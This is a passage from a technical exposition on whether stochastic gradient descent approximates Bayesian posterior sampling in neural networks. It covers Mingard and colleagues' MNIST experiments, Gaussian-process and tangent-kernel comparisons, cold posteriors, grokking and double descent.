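The bound based on P(S) helps explain the success of networks trained with SGD only if P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S). In a 2021 paper, Mingard and colleagues tested this by training the same network up to a million times from different random weights and counting how often it arrived at each function.

### How the comparison worked

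The main experiment used MNIST with two labels, 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and about 1.85 million weights. With 10,000 training images and 100 test images, the procedure went as follows:

1. Draw random starting weights from a bell curve with its tails cut off.
2. Train until the network labels all 10,000 training images correctly, then stop. Discard the run if this takes too long.
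3. Record the labels that the network gives to the 100 test images. This string of 100 zeros and ones counts as the function that the run found.
4. After 10^4 to 10^6 runs, take the share of runs that ended at each string as its P_SGD(f|S).

There are 2^100 such strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If they were all equally likely, a million runs would almost certainly produce a million different strings, so any string that turns up repeatedly shows that the runs favour some strings over others.

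A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion was confused by the use of test images, because a claim about whole functions shouldn't depend on test data. Skalse explained that the images are used only to sort networks into groups. Two trained networks would practically never agree on every conceivable image, so the researchers treated them as the same function if they agreed on these 100. The correct test labels are used only afterwards, to count a function's errors. The groups are coarse, and refining them by doubling the number of test images would roughly square the number of runs that the comparison requires.

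Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with a neural network Gaussian process instead of guess and check, accepting whatever error its assumption of infinite width brings. With squared error, the network learns to output −1 for one label and 1 for the other, and a formula gives the exact posterior over its outputs. They sampled outputs from this posterior and used their signs as labels. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, no such formula exists, so they estimated P(f) and P(S) by expectation propagation and divided P(f) by P(S).

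The estimates for cross-entropy are less reliable, because they depend on a small difference between two large numbers of bits. If P(S) is 2^-2,000 and P(f) is 2^-2,004, the posterior is 1/16, and an error of 4 bits in either exponent changes the posterior by a factor of 16. The estimated probabilities were too low, so the researchers multiplied them by a constant to make them add up to about 1. The constant was 3.59 for the main network but about 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews.

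The squared-error version has a smaller mismatch. Its formula gives almost all the weight to networks whose outputs lie within about 0.1 of −1 or 1, while the researchers stopped SGD as soon as every output had the right sign. The two criteria gave reasonably similar probabilities in a small Boolean network, where they could check.

### A few dozen functions out of 10^30

With squared error, Mingard and colleagues trained the main network a million times and drew a million samples from the posterior. The two sets had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each set. Their probabilities under SGD and under the posterior typically differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability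 of about 10^-30.

In this experiment, the networks trained with SGD mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the test images on average, slightly more than the 1.61 per cent mislabelled by the posterior samples. About 23,000 SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior samples, while only about 400 posterior samples were functions that SGD never found.

The researchers also estimated the posterior probability of functions that neither method would produce in a million attempts. They flipped test labels at random to create functions with 0 to 100 errors, and used expectation propagation to estimate the probability of each. The logarithm of the probability fell almost linearly as the number of errors rose. The fall has to be steep for accurate functions to dominate, because they are so rare. Only 166,751 of the 10^30 functions make three errors or fewer, while more than half make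 between 47 and 53. The absolute values are rough, since the estimated probabilities over all error levels added up to about 0.1 instead of 1.

The 913 shared functions provide less evidence than 913 independent results would. Mingard and colleagues found that a few difficult images caused most of the errors, and that mislabelling one image hardly affected the chance of mislabelling another. If a network gets one image wrong in 40 per cent of runs and another in 10 per cent, it gets both wrong in about 4 per cent. Multiplying single-image error rates in this way accurately reproduced the probabilities of whole functions, for both SGD and the posterior. The agreement on hundreds of functions therefore largely reflects similar error rates on a few images. It is still informative, because SGD and the Gaussian process could have made their mistakes on different images.

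### Other networks, data and optimisers

The study repeated the comparison for Fashion-MNIST with a convolutional network, for film reviews with an LSTM, and for a small set of radar signals from the ionosphere with a fully connected network. The table gives the results with squared error. "Shared functions" are those that appeared in both samples.

| Data | Error after training | Error of the posterior | Share of trained networks at shared functions | Share of the posterior at shared functions |
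|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Film reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Radar signals | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a single function accounted for more than 99 per cent of both samples, so networks with different starting weights nearly always made the same two mistakes. The weaker overlap for film reviews may just reflect small samples, since the researchers could manage only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior samples. On the radar data, with 301 training examples, nearly every trained network ended at a function in the posterior sample, but more than half of the posterior probability lay on functions that training never found, and the trained networks made fewer errors than the posterior functions. One would expect these results if the optimiser, Adam, added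 a useful bias of its own.

When Mingard and colleagues changed the architecture of the Fashion-MNIST network by adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, the most probable function with one error became more probable under both the posterior and Adam. With cross-entropy, the error after training fell from 2.25 to 1.96 per cent. So the Gaussian process could predict at least the direction of an improvement before anyone trained the network.

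The two sets of probabilities agreed more closely with more training data. On MNIST with Adam and cross-entropy, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images reduced the test error from 6.65 to 0.89 per cent and tightened the correlation. Of the networks trained on 1,000 images with Adagrad and squared error, only 40 per cent computed functions that appeared in the posterior sample.

The posterior depends on the architecture and the data but not on the optimiser, so comparing optimisers isolates the effect of training. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with four common variants of SGD, using cross-entropy and batches of 128 images. In some runs they stopped when the training error reached zero, and in others they continued for another 64 passes through the data.

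| Optimiser | Test error when training stops at zero training error | Test error after 64 more passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

All four optimisers correlated strongly with the posterior, but RMSprop made fewer than half as many errors as Adagrad. Batch size had a similar effect. Adam's error was 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 and 2.67 per cent with batches of 512, though quadrupling the learning rate (the size of each step) with the larger batches reduced it to 2.14 per cent. With squared error as the loss, larger batches gave better results. These differences amount to one or two images out of 100, and the researchers warn that the ranking of the optimisers might not hold for other test sets.

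### Why large regions might attract gradient descent

SGD is not guaranteed to behave like guess and check. The posterior depends on the volume of a function's region of weight space, while P_SGD(f|S) depends on the size of that region's basin of attraction. Starting weights almost never fit the training data, so the result also depends on the landscape between the starting point and the region, and a small region could in principle have a large basin.

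Mingard and colleagues argue heuristically that larger regions should nonetheless have larger basins if the regions differ enough in volume. Suppose the details of the landscape can make a basin up to 1,000 times larger or smaller than the volume of its region would suggest. If two regions differ in volume by a factor of 10^20, their basins still differ by a factor of at least 10^14, and SGD will practically never end in the smaller one. If the volumes differ only by a factor of ten, the details of the landscape determine which basin is larger.

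If the argument is right, agreement should break down when the posterior is less uneven. The study tested this by randomising 20 per cent of the MNIST training labels, using a test set of 50 images and squared-error loss. The posterior samples then had an average error of 5.80 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent for the trained networks. Functions in both samples made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks. SGD still found nearly all the probable functions, but about three quarters of its runs ended at functions absent from the posterior sample. This supports the argument about basins, and also shows that agreement on clean data does not carry over to badly labelled data.

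Louis and a co-author had earlier described a similar effect in evolution, which they called the arrival of the frequent. Many RNA sequences fold into the same shape, and some shapes have far more sequences than others. A randomly mutating population tends to find the common shapes first, so they can become established even if a rarer shape would work better. This resembles the 2021 experiments, in which training stopped at the first set of weights that fitted the data. Mingard and colleagues present it as an analogy that needs more work.

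Stopping early also means that SGD halts at the edge of a region, while guess and check samples from all of it. A reviewer of the study pointed out that this difference matters less than one might expect, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, for example, 99.996 per cent of the volume is within 1 per cent of the radius from the surface. The additional training in the table above let SGD move deeper into the region, improved accuracy modestly and brought the probabilities closer to the posterior.

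### Gradient noise as a source of randomness

Another explanation starts from the randomness of SGD itself. The gradient of a small batch equals the gradient on the full training set plus a random error. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore describe training by an equation that physicists use for a particle that rolls downhill while molecules jostle it, known as a Langevin equation:

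dω/dt = −dC/dω + η(t)

Here ω is a weight, η(t) is the noise and C is the total cross-entropy on the training data plus a penalty on large weights. If the noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction, a particle that moves for long enough spends time at each ω in proportion to e^(−C(ω)/T), where T measures the strength of the noise. The penalty on large weights corresponds to a bell-curve prior, so e^(−C(ω)) is proportional to the Bayesian posterior density of the weights. With T = 1, noisy gradient descent would sample from the posterior.

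In this picture, the time spent near a minimum of C depends on its breadth as well as its depth. Smith and Le estimate the total probability around a minimum ω₀ as

e^(−C(ω₀)) × √(λ/λ₁) × √(λ/λ₂) × …

where λ is the strength of the weight penalty and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the curvatures of C in different directions. A minimum that is four times as curved as another in one direction has half the probability. If it is four times as curved in 100 directions, its probability is lower by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Two minima with the same loss can therefore differ enormously in how much probability surrounds them.

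To find the strength of the noise in SGD, Smith and Le matched the variance of a single update to the variance in the Langevin equation. This gives a noise scale of

g = ε(N/B − 1) ≈ εN/B

for learning rate ε, N training examples and batches of B examples. They tested the formula on a network with 800 hidden units and 1,000 MNIST images. At a learning rate of 1, g is about 32 for batches of 30 and zero when each batch contains the whole training set. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as one would expect if accuracy depends on g. The result supports treating SGD as a noisy process with a definite noise scale, but it does not show that the process samples from the posterior.

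Both papers give reasons to doubt the argument from noise. Smith and Le note that small-batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes with the weights, so the guarantee for uniform noise does not apply. Mingard and colleagues say the comparison with physics may hold only over impractically long times, whereas their runs stopped as soon as the training error reached zero. They also note that gradient descent on the full training set, which has no batch noise, generalises almost as well as SGD when both are compared with random guessing. Noise therefore cannot be the main reason SGD agrees with the posterior. The argument about basins works without noise and seems the better explanation.

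### How much room the comparison leaves for SGD

The forum commenter who asked about the test images also doubted that the plots supported the study's conclusion. Many points lay well away from the line of equal probability, and the paper gave no statistical measure of fit. The commenter thought the correlation showed that the architecture supplies some inductive bias, but did not rule out a contribution from SGD. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to show that little bias remained after accounting for the posterior.

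This criticism seems right about the plots, but a correlation coefficient would not have helped much, because all the points depend on the same few difficult images. The comparison of optimisers is closer to what the commenter asked for, because it holds the posterior fixed and measures what changes. Skalse agreed that SGD contributes to the inductive bias, but considered its effect small compared with that of the prior. The effect is small relative to random guessing, which gets 50 per cent of the images wrong, since even the worst optimiser got fewer than 3 per cent wrong. It matters more to someone choosing between networks that already work, because the choice of optimiser could halve the number of errors.

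The plots have logarithmic axes that cover many orders of magnitude, so a factor of two is barely visible. But if it raises the share of runs that find the most probable function from 40 to 80 per cent, it can change the average error considerably. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD with cross-entropy roughly doubled the probability of the most likely function in the seven-input Boolean network, for which they could estimate the posterior from 10^10 random draws of the weights.

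Small differences would also compound on a larger test set. If images stay nearly independent, the probability of a function on 10,000 images is roughly the product of its probabilities on 100 groups of 100 images. If SGD and the posterior differ by a factor of 3 on each group, always in the same direction, they differ by 3^100, or about 10^48, on the full set. The average probability of a function also falls, from 10^-30 to about 10^-3,000, so the points on a logarithmic plot would look as close to the line as before. The approximate equality therefore applies to the logarithms of the probabilities, which is how the study's discussion describes it.

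The experiments also cover only part of the range of probabilities. A million runs cannot measure a probability far below 10^-6, and the researchers treated any function that appeared fewer than ten times as too rare to plot accurately. The posterior probabilities continue down past the average of 10^-30, and the researchers acknowledge that they can only conjecture that SGD's probabilities keep falling in the same way. This matters little for test accuracy on clean MNIST data, because the shared functions accounted for nearly 98 per cent of SGD's runs, but it leaves most of the claim about proportionality untested. In their 2025 experiments, Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex SGD's solutions to Boolean problems would be. This extends the evidence to complex functions, but not to the probabilities of individual ones.

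### An order-of-magnitude estimate and what it can show

After hearing from Mingard and reading the full paper, the commenter came to accept that the vast majority of the inductive bias comes from the prior. The reason was a rough estimate from the MNIST plots:

1. Functions with a posterior probability above about 10^-10 typically have an error of around 5 per cent.
2. SGD typically ends at functions above this threshold, and more often at the more probable ones.
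3. If SGD adds no bias of its own, its error should therefore also be around 5 per cent.
4. The observed error is of this order.

The commenter thought this left room for small contributions from SGD but was strong evidence that the posterior was the main factor.

The second step does provide evidence. At most 10^10 functions can have a posterior probability above 10^-10, so a learner that picked uniformly from the 10^30 functions that fit would find one of these high-probability functions with a probability of at most about 10^-20. SGD routinely finds one. But the correct labelling is itself one of the more probable functions, so any accurate classifier would pass this test, even one unrelated to neural networks. The overlap therefore shows that SGD and the posterior both favour accurate functions, but not that SGD is accurate because of the posterior.

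The remaining steps add little, because the predicted error hardly depends on which of the probable functions SGD finds most often. About 79 million functions make five errors or fewer on the 100 test images. A learner that chose among these uniformly at random would have an average error of 4.9 per cent and match the estimate more closely than SGD did, with its error of 1.88 per cent.

Mingard and colleagues' 2021 study also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical model of gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. The kernel's average error on MNIST was 1.69 per cent, closer to SGD's than the posterior's 1.61 per cent was. Yet the functions it found accounted for only 65.8 per cent of SGD's runs, compared with 97.70 per cent for the functions in the posterior sample. The kernel strongly favoured one function with two errors and missed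 many others that SGD found regularly. Similar error rates alone are therefore a weak test, and the posterior's agreement with SGD on individual functions is better evidence.

The estimate also would not have revealed the breakdown on partly random labels, where the error was 5.80 per cent for the posterior and 13.4 per cent for SGD. SGD's error is more than double the posterior's, but the two are of the same order of magnitude.

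## Where training departs from Bayesian sampling

The posterior in the 2021 comparison came from a Gaussian process, which describes networks with infinitely wide layers, while the trained networks had 1,024 units per layer. When the posterior and the trained networks disagree, either the training method or the difference in width could be responsible. Width matters because only networks of finite width change their internal features during training.

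### What infinite width removes

Each hidden unit responds to some pattern in the input. In a random network these patterns are arbitrary, but training can turn them into useful features, such as edges or wheels. This learning stops at infinite width, as a layer of n units shows. The network multiplies each unit's value by a random weight of 1 or −1, adds up the results and divides by √n, which keeps the total at a similar size however large n is. If training has to change the output by 1 and every unit shifts in the direction that helps, each needs to shift by only 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.001 for a million. In the limit, the output can reach any target without any single unit changing its response.

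In the supplement to their 2025 study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe feature learning in terms of how strongly a layer's responses to different inputs correlate. Suppose a random layer responds to a cat and a truck as similarly as it does to two cats. A finite network can learn to respond more similarly to the two cats and less similarly to the cat and the truck. An infinitely wide network keeps the original similarities and can only learn how to use them to combine the training labels. This is also true of infinitely wide Bayesian networks, so the Gaussian process posterior contains no learned features.

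The 2021 agreement was therefore between networks that could learn features and a Gaussian process posterior that could not. This difference evidently mattered little for telling odd digits from even ones. On a task that depends on learned features, the Gaussian process could misestimate the finite network's posterior, so a mismatch with SGD could come from that error or from SGD departing from the true posterior. The same caution applies to the error bounds that use Gaussian processes to estimate P(S).

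Mingard and colleagues accept that feature learning matters in practice, and cite work linking it to simpler functions and better generalisation. But they point out that infinitely wide networks can also memorise their training data and still generalise. They therefore think the basic reason for generalisation is unlikely to be something that the infinite-width limit leaves out, such as feature learning.

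### Finite networks that beat the limit

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) measured how much the infinite-width limit leaves out on CIFAR-10. They trained finite networks on 45,000 images with squared error, a small learning rate and no weight penalty, and compared them with the two kinds of infinitely wide network. The Gaussian process represents Bayesian sampling, and the neural tangent kernel represents gradient descent. The table shows test accuracy. Of the two convolutional networks, one averages its features over all image positions before the last layer (pooling), and the other passes them on without averaging.

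| Architecture | One trained network | Average of 64 trained networks | Gaussian process | Neural tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48% | 58% | 59% | 58% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80% | 84% | 78% | 77% |

The Gaussian process predicts by averaging over the whole posterior, so the fair comparison is with an average of trained networks. For the first two architectures, averaging the networks removes nearly all of the difference, which suggests that single networks did worse mainly because of random variation between runs. For the network with pooling, averaging widens the trained networks' lead from about 2 points to about 6. Some of this lead depends on how the images are prepared. After preprocessing that removes correlations between neighbouring pixels, a single trained network reached 84.9 per cent and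 the Gaussian process 83.5.

Lee and colleagues also found that large learning rates and weight penalties break the correspondence even in wide networks. The effect was largest in the convolutional network without pooling. In a version that scales its weights differently, accuracy rose from 60.7 to 77.5 per cent when they allowed a weight penalty, a larger learning rate and early stopping, more than 10 points above the Gaussian process. A network stopped early need not fit every training label, so it may not be among the solutions that guess and check could return.

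### Cold posteriors

Researchers can also approximate the posterior of a finite network directly, with Monte Carlo methods that wander through weight space and try to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. When Wenzel and colleagues did so in 2020, they found larger differences from SGD than Gaussian processes had shown, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledged in 2021. They also found what is now called the cold posterior effect, in which predictions improve if one sharpens the posterior artificially:

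p_T(θ|S) ∝ [P(S|θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

Here p(θ) is the prior density of the weights θ, and T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and values below 1 concentrate it on the most probable weights. Suppose two networks have the same prior density, and the first gives each of 100 correct training labels a probability of 0.95 while the second gives each 0.90. At T = 1 the first is about 220 times as probable as the second, and at T = 0.1 it is about 10^23 times as probable.

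The effect is awkward for Bayesians because the ordinary posterior makes the best predictions on average if the prior and the likelihood are right. If a sharpened posterior predicts better, then the prior, the likelihood or the approximation must be wrong. A bad prior would be the most damaging of these to the claim that the prior explains generalisation.

However, the effect does not carry over directly to guess and check. The likelihood there is 0 or 1, and raising either to a power leaves it unchanged, so cooling only narrows the bell curve from which the weights are drawn. In a ReLU network without thresholds, this shrinks all the weights by the same factor and leaves every label unchanged, so temperature has no effect. The cold posterior experiments use a softer likelihood, which increases with the network's confidence in the correct labels.

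Izmailov and colleagues used a great deal of computation to sample the posteriors of real networks in 2021. Since then, much of the suspicion about what causes the cold posterior effect has shifted to approximations of the posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) retested a text classifier that Wenzel and colleagues had used, on the same kind of film reviews. The effect was strong with methods that approximate the posterior with a bell curve, but very mild with Monte Carlo methods, which don't assume that shape. The paper favours the view that the effect is due more to crude approximations than to Bayesian learning itself.

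*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) explains how an approximation can produce the effect. Gaussian mean-field variational inference models each weight with an independent bell curve. Suppose the data fix the sum of two weights precisely, with a variance of 0.02, but leave their difference almost free, with a variance of 2. Independent bell curves cannot represent this, and the best fit gives both the sum and the difference a variance of about 0.04. Predictions that depend on the sum, as the training predictions do, are then too uncertain, and halving the temperature corrects them. Predictions that depend on the difference are far too confident and would need a higher temperature. The paper likewise finds that cold temperatures work better for data like the training data and warmer ones for unfamiliar data.

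Approximation error does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it does not fit the training data closely enough. The thesis also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood. Cold posteriors can therefore still be described as Bayesian, but this result gives less support to the account based on random weights, because that account depends on one particular prior.

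The effect also appears in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that temperature doesn't affect predictions under several conditions, one of which is having a lot of data. Such a system starts with very little. In the paper's tests on simplified video games, with five temperatures and 50 runs each, lower temperatures were clearly associated with better scores. The effect is therefore real in some settings. For ordinary classifiers, though, the effect shrinks so much when the approximation improves that it is now rather weak evidence that the posterior predicts badly.

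### Why the starting weights have to be random

There is one case in which gradient descent samples from the posterior exactly. Take a linear model with two weights and one training example, which requires that w₁ + w₂ = 2. Starting from the weights a and b, gradient descent on the squared error changes both by the same amount until the sum is right. It ends at

w₁ = 1 + (a − b)/2 and w₂ = 1 − (a − b)/2

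If the starting weights a and b come from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, then after training w₁ follows a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1/2. Bayes' rule gives the same distribution if we take those bell curves as the prior and learn that the weights sum to 2. Training fixes the sum of the weights but doesn't change their difference, so each run gives one exact sample from the posterior. This holds for linear models with any number of weights.

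If both weights start at zero, every run ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1. This is a sensible solution, but it is the average of the posterior rather than a sample from it. Skalse conceded in the forum discussion that SGD with all weights starting at zero certainly does not behave like Bayesian sampling with the starting distribution as its prior. The small ReLU network from the second section cannot train at all if its weights start at zero. The gradient for its outgoing weight v is proportional to the hidden unit's value, which is zero, and the gradients for w₁ and w₂ are proportional to v, which is also zero, so no weight ever changes. The prior gives all its probability to "always 0", so if any training label is 1, P(S) is zero and there is no posterior.

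### How long training remembers its starting point

In the linear model, a trace of the starting weights survives however long training lasts. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, by Das, Beneventano and colleagues, tests whether the same is true of realistic image networks. They multiplied the random starting weights of a nine-layer residual network by 25 different factors, from 0.1 to 2.5, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers and five batch sizes. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 6,250 runs. They measured memory as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst starting scales.

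Plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 fitted over 99.5 per cent of the training labels at every scale of starting weights. Its test accuracy was 85.0 per cent with the smallest weights and 58.6 per cent with the largest. The table shows how this gap changed with the training method.

| Training method | Gap, batches of 16 | Gap, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
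| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Training with plain SGD for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the gap. But a standard recipe, with a high learning rate, momentum, a weight penalty and altered copies of the images, removed the gap and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy, the highest in the study.

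The paper accounts for this with three clocks, each a sum over all training steps that depends on the learning rate η. The clock sums η²/b for plain SGD with batches of b examples, λη for a weight penalty of strength λ, and η for Adam and similar methods. At a learning rate of 0.001 with batches of 128, the SGD clock reaches only about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. At 0.01 with batches of 16, it reaches 4.7, and the gap falls below 10 points. The weight-penalty clock shows a similar threshold, with a gap of 17.4 points when the clock is at 0.94 and under 1 point when it is at 4.7. The formulas come from much simpler networks, so the paper treats them as a guide and not as a proven theory.

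The experiment doesn't quite support Das and colleagues' conclusion that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from training rather than from the random network. Their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard size, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant hardly affects what the network computes. Teney and colleagues had already found that a similar step removes the effect of weight size on the complexity of random networks. All 25 starting scales therefore probably gave nearly the same prior over labellings. A perfect Bayesian sampler would also have shown no gap, just like the standard recipe.

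On this reading, the result for the standard recipe is compatible with the account based on the prior, but the result for slow SGD is hard to reconcile with it. The same prior and data give the same posterior, so the posterior cannot explain a difference of 26 points. Large starting weights also make each step relatively smaller when the network normalises its values, so the runs trained differently even with identical optimiser settings. The study covers only one type of network and one data set, but it shows that a perfect fit is not enough to make SGD resemble posterior sampling.

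### The size of optimiser effects

With more ordinary settings, the differences are smaller. In the 2021 comparison on MNIST, batch size and longer training changed the error by less than two points. Mingard and colleagues also counted individual functions and found that some settings are interchangeable. Training with batches of 512 and a quadrupled learning rate found the most common functions about as often as training with batches of 128. Adam with batches of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with batches of 128.

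Mingard and colleagues cite a comparison by Keskar and colleagues in which training with small batches improved accuracy on harder data by up to 5 points. Later studies suggest that this benefit comes partly from taking more steps, because large batches reached about the same accuracy when trained for longer.

The neural tangent kernel describes training with infinitely small steps. On MNIST, it produced only functions that also appeared among the posterior samples, but it missed 22.5 per cent of the posterior and many of the functions that SGD produced. The researchers suspected that the tiny steps were the cause but had not established this. If they are right, the finite steps of SGD bring it closer to the posterior in this case, whereas in the experiments of Lee and colleagues large steps took finite networks further from their infinitely wide counterparts.

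### Grokking

Grokking is a striking example of how generalisation can depend on training time. A network fits its training data almost perfectly early on, but its accuracy on new data stays low for thousands of steps and then rises sharply. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) traces grokking to a 2022 paper by Power and colleagues and lists explanations based on weight size, the efficiency of competing circuits and the shape of the loss landscape, among others, but leaves the cause unresolved.

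*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer trained to find the remainder when x² + y is divided by 67. It builds on a 2025 analysis by four of the same researchers, which estimated that solutions that generalise take up far more of weight space than those that only memorise. The analysis also found no barrier between the two kinds of solution, since the training loss could keep falling along the way and the number of available solutions did not shrink. Yet the optimiser AdamW stayed among the memorising solutions for a long time.

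This contradicts the idea that training reaches large regions first. If the volume estimate is right, guess and check would almost always return a network that generalises here. A training run that stopped at the first perfect fit, as most runs in the 2021 study did, would instead return one that memorises.

To find out what holds the network back, Chan and colleagues measured how far the weights moved over every 20 passes through the data. The distance fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 passes and approached 0.0001 by the end of training, after 10,000 passes. They also copied partly trained networks and disturbed the copies with a little noise. Copies made at the start soon drifted apart, while those made after 100 or 1,000 passes stayed almost identical for a long time. Chan and colleagues compare this with glass, whose molecules stop moving before they have settled into their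 most probable arrangement.

They then got the network out of this state by randomly swapping about 1 per cent of the weights within each layer whenever the path through weight space became too straight. This substantially shortened the delay, as did strong random noise, even though such swaps should badly damage a carefully trained network. The result makes sense if generalising solutions fill most of the space, because random movement is then likely to find them. It also suggests that the optimiser's movements were not random enough to sample the space fairly.

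But volume depends on which weights count as likely. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) describes training that shrinks the weights, where the starting points lie on an outer shell, memorising solutions form a shell inside it, and generalising solutions form a core. A vector of a million weights drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 has a length of 1,000, give or take about 1. If the core has a radius of 500, random draws will practically never land in it. They could produce the same functions only at a larger radius, if weights that give those functions exist there. The claim that generalising solutions have more volume may therefore hold for small weights but fail for the distribution from which training starts.

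Grokking also depends on the size of the model and the data set. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats it as a race between memorising the examples and generalising from them. It measures how long each takes on arithmetic tasks based on prime numbers, where larger primes mean more training data, and finds that the delay between the two becomes consistent only above a certain model size. Its fitted curves predict that no model will grok consistently once the prime exceeds about 168, though the fit used only primes up to 139.

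Delayed generalisation, or grokking, may not require memorisation. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces a similar delay in a linear network that cannot memorise its noisy data. The network first settles on a solution that captures one of two patterns, with a large gap between training and test error, and later escapes to one that captures both. The paper suggests that "grokking" may cover several phenomena, so a delay alone does not show that training reached a small region of memorising solutions rather than a large region.

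### Could random sampling show double descent?

Shah raised double descent as another possible difference in the forum discussion. As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples, and then falls again. Shah argued that random sampling would not produce this pattern, so SGD cannot be literally the same as random sampling, though he still thought that most of the bias came from the architecture and the starting distribution.

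A small linear model shows that random sampling can produce such a peak. Suppose the first training example requires w₁ = 0, and the second requires w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 0.5, where the 0.5 is noise. The only perfect fit has w₂ = 5, an extreme value that will ruin predictions on inputs where the second feature is large. Gradient descent must return this fit, and so must guess and check, though with continuous weights it has to accept fits within a tiny tolerance. Adding a third weight, so that the second example requires w₁ + 0.1w₂ + w₃ = 0.5, allows many perfect fits. If the weights come from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior for w₂ has a mean of about 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 1, so a value near 5 is very unlikely.

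The double descent peak thus comes from forcing a model that can barely fit noisy data to fit it exactly, and it does not depend on how one finds the fit. Mingard and colleagues report that double descent also appears in neural network Gaussian processes and several other methods that do not use SGD. A Bayesian learner that allows for noise in the labels need not fit them exactly, so Shah's argument is stronger for such a learner. His argument also applies to double descent over training time, where test error falls, rises and falls again during a single run, because guess and check has no training time and so cannot produce this pattern.

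### Two claims about the prior

In 1995, the statistician Leo Breiman asked why networks with so many parameters do not overfit. Mingard and colleagues offer the prior as the main answer and treat the difference between two well-tuned networks as a separate matter. The two questions need different baselines, and for Breiman's the baseline is a learner that picks at random among all functions that fit the training data. It would get 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images right. The Gaussian processes of Lee and colleagues got 59 to 78 per cent right without any gradient descent, so the prior can provide most of a useful network's advantage over that baseline.

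The second claim compares one trained network with another, and the prior explains only some of the differences between them. It explains part of the effect of architecture, since the three designs ranked in the same order as Gaussian processes and as trained networks. Batch size, learning rate and training time don't change the prior, so it cannot explain their effects.

The distinction is useful, but some of the evidence is hard to place on either side of it. The 26-point gap in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* is far larger than the 5 points that Mingard and colleagues had in mind as fine-tuning, although the worst networks still did much better than chance. Grokking is a harder case, because a network in the memorising phase fits its training data but can be no better than chance on new data, which is the failure the prior is supposed to prevent. Mingard and colleagues wrote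 that crediting SGD with solving Breiman's problem would require showing that other optimisation methods find solutions that generalise significantly less well. In grokking, the same optimiser finds both kinds of solution, and the outcome depends on when training stops.

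## Whether networks drawn at random until they fit also generalise

Guess and check draws random weights until a network fits the training data. Unlike gradient descent, it uses no gradients and makes each attempt independently of the last. If the networks that fit also generalise, the reason must lie in the architecture, the distribution of the random weights and the data.

Guess and check directly tests the volume hypothesis, the claim that networks that generalise well fill most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. Volume here means probability under the distribution of the random weights, so guess and check returns good and bad networks in proportion to the volumes they fill. It also samples the exact posterior of a network of ordinary width, which the 2021 comparison could only approximate with a Gaussian process. Researchers disagree mostly about how the networks it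 returns compare with those trained with SGD, not about whether they beat chance.

The drawback of guess and check is that it needs 1/P(S) draws on average to find one network that fits. With two classes, if a random network had a 1/2 chance of labelling each image correctly, independently of the others, this would take 65,536 draws for 16 images, 4.3 billion for 32 and about 10^30 for 100. With ten classes and a 1/10 chance per image, 30 images would take 10^30 draws. The prior makes real labels somewhat more probable than this, but the number of draws still grows exponentially. Direct tests have therefore used two classes and a few dozen images at most.

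### Two classes and sixteen images

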